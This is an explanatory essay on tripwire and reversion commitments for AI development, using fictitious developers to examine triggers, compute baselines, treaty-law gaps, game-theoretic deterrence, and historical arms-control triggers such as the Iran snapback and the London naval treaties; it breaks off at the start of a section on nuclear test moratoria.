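# Tripwire and reversion commitments among AI developers and states: how triggers and baselines are defined

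## What a tripwire and reversion commitment is

A tripwire and reversion commitment is a promise by the parties to return to an earlier way of behaving if a stated event occurs. States have long put such promises into arms-control agreements, and AI developers have put related ones into their safety policies since 2023. In AI, the earlier behaviour is usually slower or more cautious development, but it can also be the unrestricted development that took place before anyone agreed to a limit.

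Suppose two fictitious AI developers, Alder and Birch, sign an agreement to test each of their new models on 20 simulated break-ins to computer networks. If a model from either company completes 12 of them without human help, both companies must stop every training run that uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This agreement is very short, but it has most of the difficulties of a real one.

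### The parts of the agreement

The event Alder and Birch fear is a model that can attack real networks on its own. Nobody can observe this directly until it does harm, so the companies rely on a measurement, the 20 exercises, and a threshold, the measured value at which the condition counts as met (here 12 successes). Together these make up the trigger, or tripwire, which is a condition stated in advance whose occurrence obliges or frees a party to change its behaviour. A model might complete 12 exercises and still be useless against a real network. This would be a false alarm, in which a trigger is declared met although the event it stands for did not happen.

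Somebody also has to declare that a model has passed, and Alder and Birch did not settle who. If each company grades only its own models, the company that would have to stop has a reason to undercount successes. If each may grade the other's, the company that is behind has a reason to count 12 successes when there were 11, since a halt would hurt the leader more. A trigger is self-judged if the party that wishes to act on it may declare it met on its own authority. An outside evaluator would avoid both temptations but would need access to unreleased models.

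The action is to stop large training runs. This is a pause, which leaves existing models in place, and the developer may keep selling even the one that passed the test. A rollback goes further by withdrawing or deleting existing models or capacity. The choice affects the breakout time, the time a party would need to get from what is permitted to what is dangerous. A company could restart within days if it had paused and left its chips in their racks, but not if it had dismantled them.

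The baseline is the level, state or rate to which the parties return. Alder and Birch chose 10^25 operations. If neither company had ever observed that limit before, they would not strictly be returning to it, because 10^25 would just be a number they agreed on. If Alder's largest run before signing used 3 × 10^25 operations and Birch's used 8 × 10^24, the halt would stop Alder from repeating a run of that size but would not yet restrict Birch. The companies' obligations would have been quite different if they had chosen the models that existed on the day of signing, or the previous year's pace of growth, as the baseline.

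The agreement doesn't say how the halt ends. A model that has passed the test will always have passed it, so the halt is permanent on paper. In practice, it probably lasts until one of the companies loses patience. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls a condition that loosens the restrictions when met a relaxation condition, and one that ends the agreement for good a termination condition. The omission is common. Finke surveyed the main nuclear treaties, along with naval, biological and environmental ones, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave before the goal is met.

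### Two directions of reversion

Under the agreement as signed, a danger sign leads to less training. This is reversion to restraint, a return to slower or lower-capability development through a pause or a rollback. Holden Karnofsky describes a similar idea, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model shows a specified capability, specified safeguards or a halt will follow.

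The companies could add a clause that releases a company that has kept the halt if the other breaks it, or if a company outside the agreement trains above 10^25 operations. This is reversion to freedom of action, meaning release from a restraint because another party or an outsider did not observe it. A snapback, which restores earlier measures unless someone acts to stop it, can have a similar effect, as with the United Nations sanctions that states had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

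One agreement can contain both clauses, and there is good reason to include both, since few parties will accept a halt that continues to bind them while a rival ignores it. The clauses conflict when one event gives reason to apply both. Suppose that Cedar, a company outside the agreement, trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and the model completes 15 of the 20 exercises. This is the danger that Alder and Birch agreed to halt for, but it also means a competitor has pulled ahead, which is a reason to release them. As drafted, only their own models count towards the halt, so Cedar's model releases both companies just when the danger is greatest. The drafters should decide in advance whether to let Cedar's model trigger the halt too, or to limit the release so that Alder and Birch may match Cedar but go no further.

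A mistaken release can also do more harm than a mistaken pause. A false alarm that leads to a pause delays training by some months, but a false accusation that releases Birch may end the agreement, because Alder can then cite Birch's renewed training as grounds for its own release.

Finke's example of an agreement between states also pairs a restraint with a release. China and the members of NATO accept a limit on the computation used to train a model, and a signatory may withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke's representative case of such circumstances is an outsider, previously far behind, that acquires the chips for a training run at the limit. The limit is always in force, with no danger sign needed to trigger it, but the release works as it does for Birch.

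### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A rule about "frontier models" therefore covers different systems every year unless the drafters define the term by a specific date or numerical threshold.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer therefore can't fully roll back a model once other people have downloaded or stolen the weights, because it can delete only its own copy.

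Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is the product of the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed achieved and the running time. Ten thousand chips capable of 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, but it only loosely predicts what the model will be able to do. Finke notes that even a cap below current levels of training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

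A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, usually in a field where the ability would be dangerous. Karnofsky's worked example is a model that can advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal test would have one group of novices try to make the weapon with the model's help and a control group try without it, but nobody can run this test because it would involve making and releasing the weapon. A laboratory study with a harmless substitute is closer to practical, but it is slow and expensive. When the primer was written, most evaluations were much simpler, such as sets of questions about chemistry and biology.

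The simple tests are deliberately easier than the feared task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to manage that task. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model can do the feared task, and it can reflect memorised answers to similar tasks. These evaluations are therefore better at showing that a model is still far from a tripwire than at showing that it has reached one. Even a failure counts only if the testers made a serious effort to get the best performance out of the model.

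A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon will be shorter. To use a time horizon as a threshold, the parties must therefore specify the success rate and the set of tasks as well as the number of hours.

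### What treaty law supplies when a text is silent

Alder and Birch are companies, so international law will not fill gaps in their agreement. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on how treaties work and end, applies to agreements between states that are in writing and governed by international law. A developer must instead be held to its word by a contract, national law or concern for its reputation. A state's signature may not be enough either, since many treaties bind a state only once it has ratified them. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a human-rights treaty, lists 21 signatories and, as of October 2026, one ratification, by the European Union.

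As of December 2026, states have published no binding agreement to return AI development to an earlier level in response to a danger sign or a rival's breach. The closest measures are a US–China dialogue and incident channel, and a November understanding between the two countries on human control of military AI. The dialogue and channel have no enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The understanding appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

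Suppose Alder and Birch are states and their agreement is a treaty. Under Article 54 of the Convention, in the official British text from the FCDO (1980), the United Kingdom's foreign ministry, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no provision on withdrawal, Article 56 allows it only if the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the withdrawing party must give at least twelve months' notice. That is a long time for AI. Finke recommends four months' notice for a compute cap, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and signatories would want to be free of the cap before an outsider with a new data centre overtakes them.

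Article 60 also provides that if one side materially breaches a two-party treaty, the other may terminate it or suspend it in whole or in part. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The definition sets no minimum size for the violation, so lawyers could argue at length over whether a training run 10 per cent over the cap is a material breach.

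The rules are tighter when a treaty has more than two parties. The other parties may terminate or suspend it by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations if the treaty is one where a breach by one party radically changes every party's position. A cap on frontier training seems to be such a treaty, because each competitor that complied would fall behind the violator, but no court has considered one yet.

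Cedar, the outsider, has breached nothing, so Article 60 does not apply to it. That leaves Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances. A party may invoke such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories is a likely case. This seems optimistic. Anyone negotiating an AI treaty today would foresee that possibility, and the more openly the negotiators discuss it, the harder it becomes to call it unforeseen later. The last condition is also a problem, because Cedar's success would make the cap more painful to keep without changing what it requires. States that want to be released when an outsider catches up should write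 that into the treaty.

Article 65 requires a state that relies on breach or changed circumstances to notify the other parties of its reasons and proposed action, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. The state therefore first decides for itself whether the trigger has been met, and other parties can then challenge that decision.

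These rules all concern release, and none of them requires a state to train less because a model has passed a test. The parties therefore have to revert to restraint only where they have agreed to do so in writing.

Release from a treaty also does not restore the earlier situation. Under Article 70, termination frees the parties from further performance but does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation already created by carrying out the treaty. By contrast, under Article 69, which covers treaties that were invalid from the start, a party may require the others to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without the acts performed in reliance on the treaty. Suspension under Article 72 is milder than termination. The parties need not perform while it lasts, but they must refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption.

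Suppose Alder closed a data centre to comply with the cap while Birch secretly trained a model far above it. Alder terminates the treaty for breach and may now train as it likes, but it does not get back its data centre or the lost time, and Birch still has the model. Alder may have a claim for reparation under the separate law of state responsibility, a question Article 73 leaves open, but it would have to pursue that claim against a state that has just cheated. If the parties want Birch to delete the model, or both sides to go back to 10^25 operations, they must write that baseline into the treaty. They can do so because Article 70 applies only "unless the treaty otherwise provides". The clause must also continue to bind after termination, or it will lapse with the rest of the treaty when Alder needs it.

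## Why the prospect of reversion can hold an agreement together

No court is likely to force a state to keep a halt on AI training, and a company that trains in secret may never be taken to court. Alder and Birch will therefore keep their halt only while each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. The prospect that the other will resume training in response to a breach can make keeping the halt the better choice. Game theory gives the conditions under which it does, and they become much stricter once the parties can be wrong about each other.

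### When one breach ends the halt for good

The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every quarter, each company either keeps the halt or secretly trains above the limit. The table gives Alder's payoffs for one quarter, and Birch's mirror them.

| | Birch keeps the halt | Birch trains |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps the halt | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Alder trains | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. If the companies played it only once, each would do better by training regardless of what the other did (5 rather than 3 if the other didn't train, and 1 rather than 0 if it did). Both would therefore train and get 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had trained.

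Repetition lets Alder make its later conduct depend on Birch's. Under the harshest rule, which game theorists call a grim trigger, a single observed breach ends the halt permanently. Birch would then gain T − R once from a breach and lose R − P in every later quarter.

Whether this deters Birch depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the weight it gives to a payoff one quarter from now relative to the same payoff today. A company has a low δ if it is about to run out of money or expects the halt to stop mattering soon. If there is a 10 per cent chance each quarter that the halt will stop mattering, δ is at most 0.9, however patient the company is.

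Keeping the halt for ever is worth R/(1 − δ) to Birch. Breaking it is worth T now and P in every quarter after that, or T + δP/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, this gives δ ≥ 0.5. If the reversion lasts two quarters, after which both companies return to the halt, the discounted loss over those two quarters must at least equal the gain. This requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. A reversion of one quarter would never be enough, because Birch would gain 2 now and lose only 2 later, which it values less than 2 now.

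The length of a "quarter" in this model represents the time Alder needs to notice a breach and respond. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) explicitly includes this detection lag in a model of agreements between states. If the lag is n quarters, Birch collects the 5 n times before Alder responds, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the halt holds with a lag of six quarters but not seven.

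Fearon's model also implies that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the party with the worse terms loses less if the agreement collapses. Suppose Alder was ahead when it signed, so the halt is worth only 2 a quarter to it. Alder then needs a δ of at least 0.75, while Birch still needs only 0.5.

### Reversions that follow from a mistake

The example so far assumes that Alder sees every breach. In practice it would see Birch's electricity use, its chip purchases and the abilities of its next model, and any of these can look suspicious for innocent reasons. Tests of AI capability also have errors.

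Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each quarter that the evidence wrongly points to a breach. The chance of at least one false alarm in five years is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Under a grim trigger, the halt would probably end within five years even if nobody cheated. With a 1 per cent chance each quarter, the chance of a false alarm over the same period is still about 18 per cent.

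*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so it cannot tell whether a low price comes from overproduction or weak demand. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume the restriction.

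A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes it more likely that the price will fall below the trigger. The restriction holds if the extra profit is no greater than the extra risk of a reversion multiplied by what the reversion would cost. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so they all know that a low price was due to weak demand. They still have to go through with the price war, because if they let a low price pass, overproduction would become profitable from then on.

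In Green and Porter's worked example, a trade association publishes prices weekly, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks, and each reversion lasts ten weeks. This produces roughly one price war a year, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time in reversion even though they all keep to the agreement. The numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model, price wars keep a cartel going, though observers had usually taken them as a sign that it was failing.

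The same calculation works for Alder and Birch. Let q be the chance of a false alarm in a quarter when nobody cheats, p the chance that the trigger is met in a quarter when somebody does, and n the number of quarters that a reversion lasts. With the payoffs in the table, cheating doesn't pay if

δ(p − 2q)(1 − δⁿ) ≥ 1 − δ.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they loosen the link between cheating and reversion and also make the halt less valuable to keep. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent each quarter. If the trigger catches half of all breaches in the quarter when they happen, reversion has to last four quarters to deter cheating, compared with two if detection were perfect. The companies would then spend about one quarter in six training without limits, even though neither had cheated. If the trigger catches only a fifth of breaches, monitoring is too weak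 for even permanent reversion to deter cheating.

It is unclear whether real parties would return to the halt on schedule. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory, among others, in experiments and found some support for it, but permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. If AI developers behave the same way, a reversion meant to last a year could easily become permanent.

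### Arms races

George Downs and David Rocke applied the logic of conditional retaliation to arms races, where states often respond to each other's weapons programmes without any written agreement. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* they simulated two states that each start by building arms at the rate it finds best for itself. State A can slow down as a cooperative gesture, but it doesn't know how State B will respond. State B may match A's last change, answer a slowdown with a smaller one, or keep building regardless.

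Downs and Rocke compared seven strategies for A against each of these rivals. The best strategy depended on how likely A thought each kind of rival was. They also had to assume some bias in how the states perceived each other's moves. A larger bias than they chose made this kind of bargaining almost impossible, and they thought a smaller one would be historically naive. For an AI halt, this suggests that better information about a rival could matter more than a stronger threat.

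A more demanding agreement also needs a stronger threat to enforce it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with two states that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a reversion of two periods to enforce it, and even permanent reversion cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper treaties need longer punishments and some are too deep to enforce.

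Downs and colleagues argued that states comply with treaties because they mostly sign ones that require little of them. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms, for example, froze the number of American missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none. Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly comply although enforcement is rare. These scholars attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, limited capacity or changed conditions, and thought that retaliation risked starting a long cycle of reprisals.

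This reply is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some later arms treaties required deep cuts but provided little enforcement, and they attribute this partly to the collapse of the Soviet system. For AI, the argument implies that good compliance with a cap far above anyone's planned training runs would be weak evidence that a real halt would hold.

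### Pausing together after a danger sign

In all these models, the threat is a reversion to freedom of action, in which Alder will train if Birch does. Reversion to restraint poses a different problem. Suppose one of Alder's models has just passed the test of simulated break-ins, and the result frightens both companies. Each would now prefer a joint pause even to racing ahead alone. Each company's payoff is 4 if both pause, 3 if it races while the other pauses, 2 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone.

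This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Neither company wants to exploit the other, so a joint pause is stable without punishment. Each company may still race because it fears the other will. If Alder thinks Birch will pause with probability x, pausing is worth 4x to Alder and racing is worth 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x. Alder should pause only if x is at least 2/3.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses this game for states that suspect each other of being aggressive by nature. With the payoffs above, the paper's formula allows a joint pause only if each side puts the chance that the other is aggressive by nature at 1/3 or less. Trust on one side is not enough, because if Birch knows that Alder is well-meaning but also knows that Alder suspects Birch, Birch will expect Alder to race and will race too.

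The companies can tolerate more suspicion if one of them moves first and the other can see what it does. Suppose Alder moves first. If it races, Birch will too, so racing is worth 2 to Alder, never 3. Alder should therefore pause if it thinks the probability that Birch will follow is at least 1/2, rather than the 2/3 required when neither can see the other's choice. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Birch will mistake the pause for continued training, the required probability rises to about 56 per cent. If that chance is 25 per cent, the required probability is 2/3 again, and going first no longer helps.

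It also matters whether Alder learns of the mistake. In the repeated version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, two well-meaning players eventually learn to trust each other if both see every misreading. If a misreading stays private, their beliefs can diverge, and a single error can lead to a long or even permanent conflict. Alder and Birch would therefore benefit from both seeing all the monitoring evidence, including the evidence about their own conduct.

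This assumes that both companies believe the danger sign. Suppose racing alone pays 5 if the alarm is false and 1 if the danger is real, while the other payoffs stay the same. A company that thinks the two are equally likely expects 3 from racing alone, which gives the assurance game above. A company that puts the chance of real danger below 1/4 expects more than 4 and would rather race while the other pauses. For that company the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and keeping it in the pause will take a threat. A trigger that everyone finds convincing can therefore remove much of the need for punishment.

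Very great danger creates the opposite problem for deterrence. If racing together would be worse for Alder than pausing alone, Alder would be better off continuing its pause even after Birch broke the agreement. Birch could then ignore any threat by Alder to resume training.

### Where AI may not fit the models

In the models the game continues after a breach, but a company that trains secretly might gain a lead so large that its rivals can no longer catch up or retaliate. Suppose a quarter of cheating brings such a lead with probability w, that the lead is worth 5 in every later quarter, and that permanent reversion follows otherwise. Deterrence then requires δ(1 − w) ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, w must be below about 44 per cent, or below about 9 per cent if the lead is worth 20 a quarter.

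The best reply is to set the trigger early. A company that has just started assembling chips for a forbidden run does not yet have the model, so a trigger tied to chips or electricity could be met while w is still small. Alder needs to detect the breach and respond within Birch's breakout time. Dismantling data centres would lengthen that time, but it would also slow Alder's return to training, so it helps only if Alder notices the rebuilding soon after it starts.

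A foreseeable end to the competition also weakens the agreement. If both companies knew the last quarter in which the halt would matter, neither could deter the other from cheating in that quarter. Because both would expect that cheating, the threat of reversion would not deter cheating in the quarter before either, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the date prevents this unravelling, although δ still falls as the end seems nearer.

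A developer that cheats also keeps what it gains. A price war leaves firms roughly where they began, but a quarter of secret training leaves Birch with a better model. If that model raises Birch's payoff after reversion from 1 to 2, the δ required to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If it raises the payoff to 3, Birch does as well after reversion as under the halt, so the threat of reversion no longer deters it. False alarms also do more harm than in a cartel, because both companies will have stronger models when they return to the halt.

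This is more serious the longer Birch's advantage lasts. If the model is worth an extra 1 a quarter for a year, until Alder catches up, a reversion of four quarters is still enough to deter Birch at δ = 0.9, compared with two if Birch kept nothing. Requiring Birch to delete the model would restore the original calculation if Alder could verify that no copies remained, but that seems much harder to verify than a halt in training.

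Finally, Alder may prefer to forgive. Once Birch has cheated, a reversion hurts both, and both would gain by returning immediately to the halt. If Birch expects this, the threat no longer deters it. Downs and colleagues describe something similar under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected.

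Parties can reduce this temptation by making reversion automatic. Downs and colleagues recount that under the old world trade rules, either party to a dispute could veto retaliation, and states used sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization's rules, retaliation now goes ahead unless the members unanimously reject it.

Alder and Birch could also choose a punishment that the victim would not want to waive. If Birch cheated, it might have to keep the halt for a quarter while Alder trains freely. Birch would get 0 and Alder 5, so Alder would gain nothing by forgiving, and at δ = 0.9 one such quarter is enough to deter cheating. But this punishment requires proof of who cheated, which Green and Porter's firms never have. It also means more training, which is a poor punishment if the companies agreed to the halt because they feared what larger models could do.

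Some parties may threaten reversion even when nobody has cheated. Fearon points out that a state can threaten to end its cooperation to win better terms, as the United States has done in trade disputes. Letting each party judge for itself whether a trigger has been met would make such threats easier, and so might clauses in developers' safety policies that loosen a commitment when a rival moves ahead.

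Patience helps prevent cheating, but it prolongs bargaining, because parties that care more about the future have more to gain from better terms and so hold out longer. In Fearon's model, halving the rate at which states discount the future doubles the expected length of a standoff once one has begun. Patient companies that wait until after a reversion to negotiate the terms of return could therefore spend a long time training without limits. They would do better to settle those terms when they sign the agreement.

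## How arms-control agreements have defined triggers

Treaty drafters have to define a breach in words and decide who may declare one, whereas game theory models assume the players know in advance what counts. Some triggers depend on a breach by another party, others on what an outsider does, and a few on little more than a party's opinion that its security has suffered. Nearly all of them let a party revert to freedom of action. None of the best-known triggers works like Alder and Birch's, which obliges everyone to do less when a party's own work shows a sign of danger.

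### Breach by another party

In 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that it kept to the limits. The six powers worried that if Iran cheated, a permanent member of the Security Council might veto new sanctions. They therefore wanted a way to restore the old sanctions that nobody could block, as Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in the Just Security interview *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back at* (2025).

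The result was the snapback in Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). It has four steps:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance of commitments".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
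3. The draft fails if a permanent member vetoes it or if fewer than nine of the fifteen members support it.
4. If the Council has not adopted the draft by the end of the thirtieth day, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time. Four of them impose sanctions.

Because the Council votes on continuing the relief, a veto brings the sanctions back.

The resolution doesn't define "significant", and the notifying state doesn't need the IAEA to agree with it. The Council said only that it intended to consider the views of the states involved and any advisory board opinion. The notifying state can stop the process by reporting within the 30 days that the parties have resolved the issue. Otherwise Iran needs the draft to pass, which takes nine votes and no veto. A permanent member can therefore declare a breach and then veto the draft, which makes the trigger self-judged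 in practice. Germany, which has no veto, could give notice but would depend on other members to defeat the draft.

The snapback mechanism in the Iran nuclear deal works against only one party. The United States left the deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying, and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran could not usefully respond with the snapback, which would only have added more sanctions on Iran. Instead, it exceeded the deal's limits from July 2019.

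The United States made the first attempt to use the snapback in August 2020, when a United Nations arms embargo on Iran was about to expire. The American government argued that it still had the right to give notice because Resolution 2231 names the United States as a participant. The other parties and the Council's president replied that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) reports that the United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions had returned, that Secretary-General António Guterres wrote the same day that he could not proceed because of the uncertainty, and that a new American administration reversed the claim in February 2021. The IAEA had already verified that Iran was over the limits, so the dispute was mainly about who could declare a breach.

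France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the deal and in 2025 still had the right to trigger the snapback, but that right would lapse when Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October. In June, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran had suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. The three European states offered to extend the snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium. On 28 August they gave notice. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the draft to continue the sanctions relief, so it would have failed even without a veto. A Chinese and Russian proposal to allow another six months failed on 26 September. The old resolutions took effect again at the deadline, on the evening of 27 September in New York.

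The expiry date probably explains much of this timing. After 18 October the Europeans would have needed a new resolution, and Davenport thought the Council was unlikely to put new pressure on Iran unless the country moved openly towards a weapon. A trigger that expires gives its holder a reason to use it shortly before the deadline, even if more time for talks would suit both sides.

China, Iran and Russia did not accept the result. In a letter of 18 October, they argued that the Europeans had no standing to invoke the snapback, because the Europeans had stopped meeting their own commitments and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. They also claimed that Resolution 2231 had expired. The Council has few ways to make states apply sanctions, so this kind of disagreement can determine whether the restored sanctions are actually applied.

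Iran's president called the sanctions illegal but said that his country would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons. Iran also said that it would suspend an arrangement it had reached with the IAEA less than three weeks earlier to restart cooperation (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The restored resolutions require Iran to stop enriching uranium, but Iran insisted that it would not. American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University. It is hard to know how much the snapback contributed to the strikes, since both countries had bombed Iran before it.

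By 2025, the snapback of United Nations sanctions was a weak punishment. American sanctions had already ended nearly all the trade that the deal allowed, and Davenport expected the UN sanctions to have little further economic effect. In repeated-game terms, Iran's payoff under the deal had fallen so close to its payoff without one that the threat of reversion could hardly deter it.

### Building by an outsider

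In *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, Schwab compares nuclear agreements made since 1963 with agreements on chemical and biological weapons, and asks whether the nuclear design could transfer to AI, which is harder to inspect physically. The naval treaties of the 1930s dealt more directly with the problem of a rival that never signed, which an AI agreement is likely to face too.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, Japan and the United States, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, therefore let a party exceed the limits if new construction by a country not bound by them materially affected its national security "in the opinion of that Party". The party had to specify the increase and give reasons, but did not have to wait before building. The other two could then make a proportionate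 increase in the same category of ship.

Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 to keep old destroyers beyond its limit of 150,000 tons. Time magazine attributed this to Germany's naval rearmament. Britain's move allowed the other parties to keep more destroyers too, but Japan wanted to take part of the increase in submarines, and the United States objected. The Evening Post's *ESCALATOR CLAUSE* (1936) reported that Japan then invoked the clause three days before the treaty expired, to keep 15,598 excess tons of submarines. Another newspaper report, *NAVAL FREEDOM* (1937), described this as a reply to the American objection.

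Germany's fleet was a plausible reason for Britain to keep more destroyers, but a much weaker one for Japan to keep more submarines. The New Zealand Herald's *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936) argued that the American and Japanese increases rested only "ostensibly" on Britain's decision, and that the real reasons had to do with Japan's plans in mainland Asia. Since each release justified the next, a party could wait for another to invoke the clause and then do what it already wanted to do.

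Britain, France and the United States signed a second London treaty in March 1936, after Japan walked out of the negotiations. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains several triggers, some of which release the parties from more of their obligations than others.

The simplest trigger in the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 concerned battleship guns. The treaty limited their calibre to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington naval treaty had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, according to American diplomatic papers published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, and the limit rose. Nobody had to interpret Japan's intentions or declare a violation, and everyone knew the new limit in advance. The disadvantage was that Japan could raise the limit for other navies by doing nothing.

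A different escalator clause, Article 25, covered the size of ships. It applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a vessel beyond the treaty's limits, such as a battleship of more than 35,000 tons. Unlike the 1930 clause, it required a specific fact about a ship, though each party could still judge how far it needed to depart from the limits in response. A party had to tell the others exactly what departure it proposed and why, and all of them would then consult to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, each party could depart from the limits for the rest of the treaty's term, unless they had agreed otherwise.

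Article 26 was much vaguer, covering any other change of circumstances that, in a party's opinion, materially affected its security. However, it allowed the party to depart only from the building programme it had declared for that year, and the treaty's limits on ships continued to apply. A party also could not cite another party's construction within those limits as a reason to depart from its programme.

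The parties used Article 25 in early 1938, when they heard that Japan was building battleships of 46,000 tons, according to Time. They asked Japan whether this was true. Japan declined to give details and, as *DETAILS REFUSED* (1938) reported, saw "no logical reasoning" in treating its silence as a sign that it was building such ships. Japan's objection was reasonable, because it had not signed the treaty and so had no duty to report anything.

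The American government was also uneasy about using Article 25. In a March 1938 telegram in the Office of the Historian's collection, it said it wanted to choose the size of its battleships without a new upper limit, but saw a serious objection in the lack of "completely convincing evidence" that a country outside the treaty had authorised or built an oversized ship. Later that month it agreed to use the article on a different argument, proposed in another telegram from the Office of the Historian, that Japan's refusal to provide information left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. Britain gave the same reason when it invoked the clause, and Japan did not intend to reply to either government, according to the Evening Post's *JAPAN NOT REPLYING* (1938).

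The release did not end all restraint. The consultations ended on 30 June with a new limit of 45,000 tons, which even the United States accepted after first asking for no ceiling. Duff Cooper, Britain's navy minister, told Parliament that the limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest on which the parties could agree (Hansard, 1938). Britain announced that for the present it would build nothing above 40,000 tons. France had said that it would not invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons (*NAVY STRENGTH*, 1938).

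The suspicion was correct, as Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of about 64,000 tons. The parties had recognised the breach of their limit but greatly underestimated its size, and the ship that had prompted their new ceiling still far exceeded it.

Treating silence as evidence worked in this case, but it would also have released the parties if Japan had been bluffing or just secretive. Alder and Birch would face the same choice with Cedar, which owes them no reports on its training runs. If they require proof, Cedar can avoid setting off the trigger by keeping its data centres secret, but if they accept silence as evidence, almost any private company could release them. As a compromise, they could require both a refusal to answer and some physical evidence, such as large purchases of chips.

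### Nuclear tests and missile deployments

In 1992, the US Congress passed a law that suspended nuclear tests, allowed a small number until September 1996, and banned them after that unless a foreign state conducted a test. Any foreign test would lift the ban, even if it did not threaten the United States, and nobody had to declare that the condition had been met.

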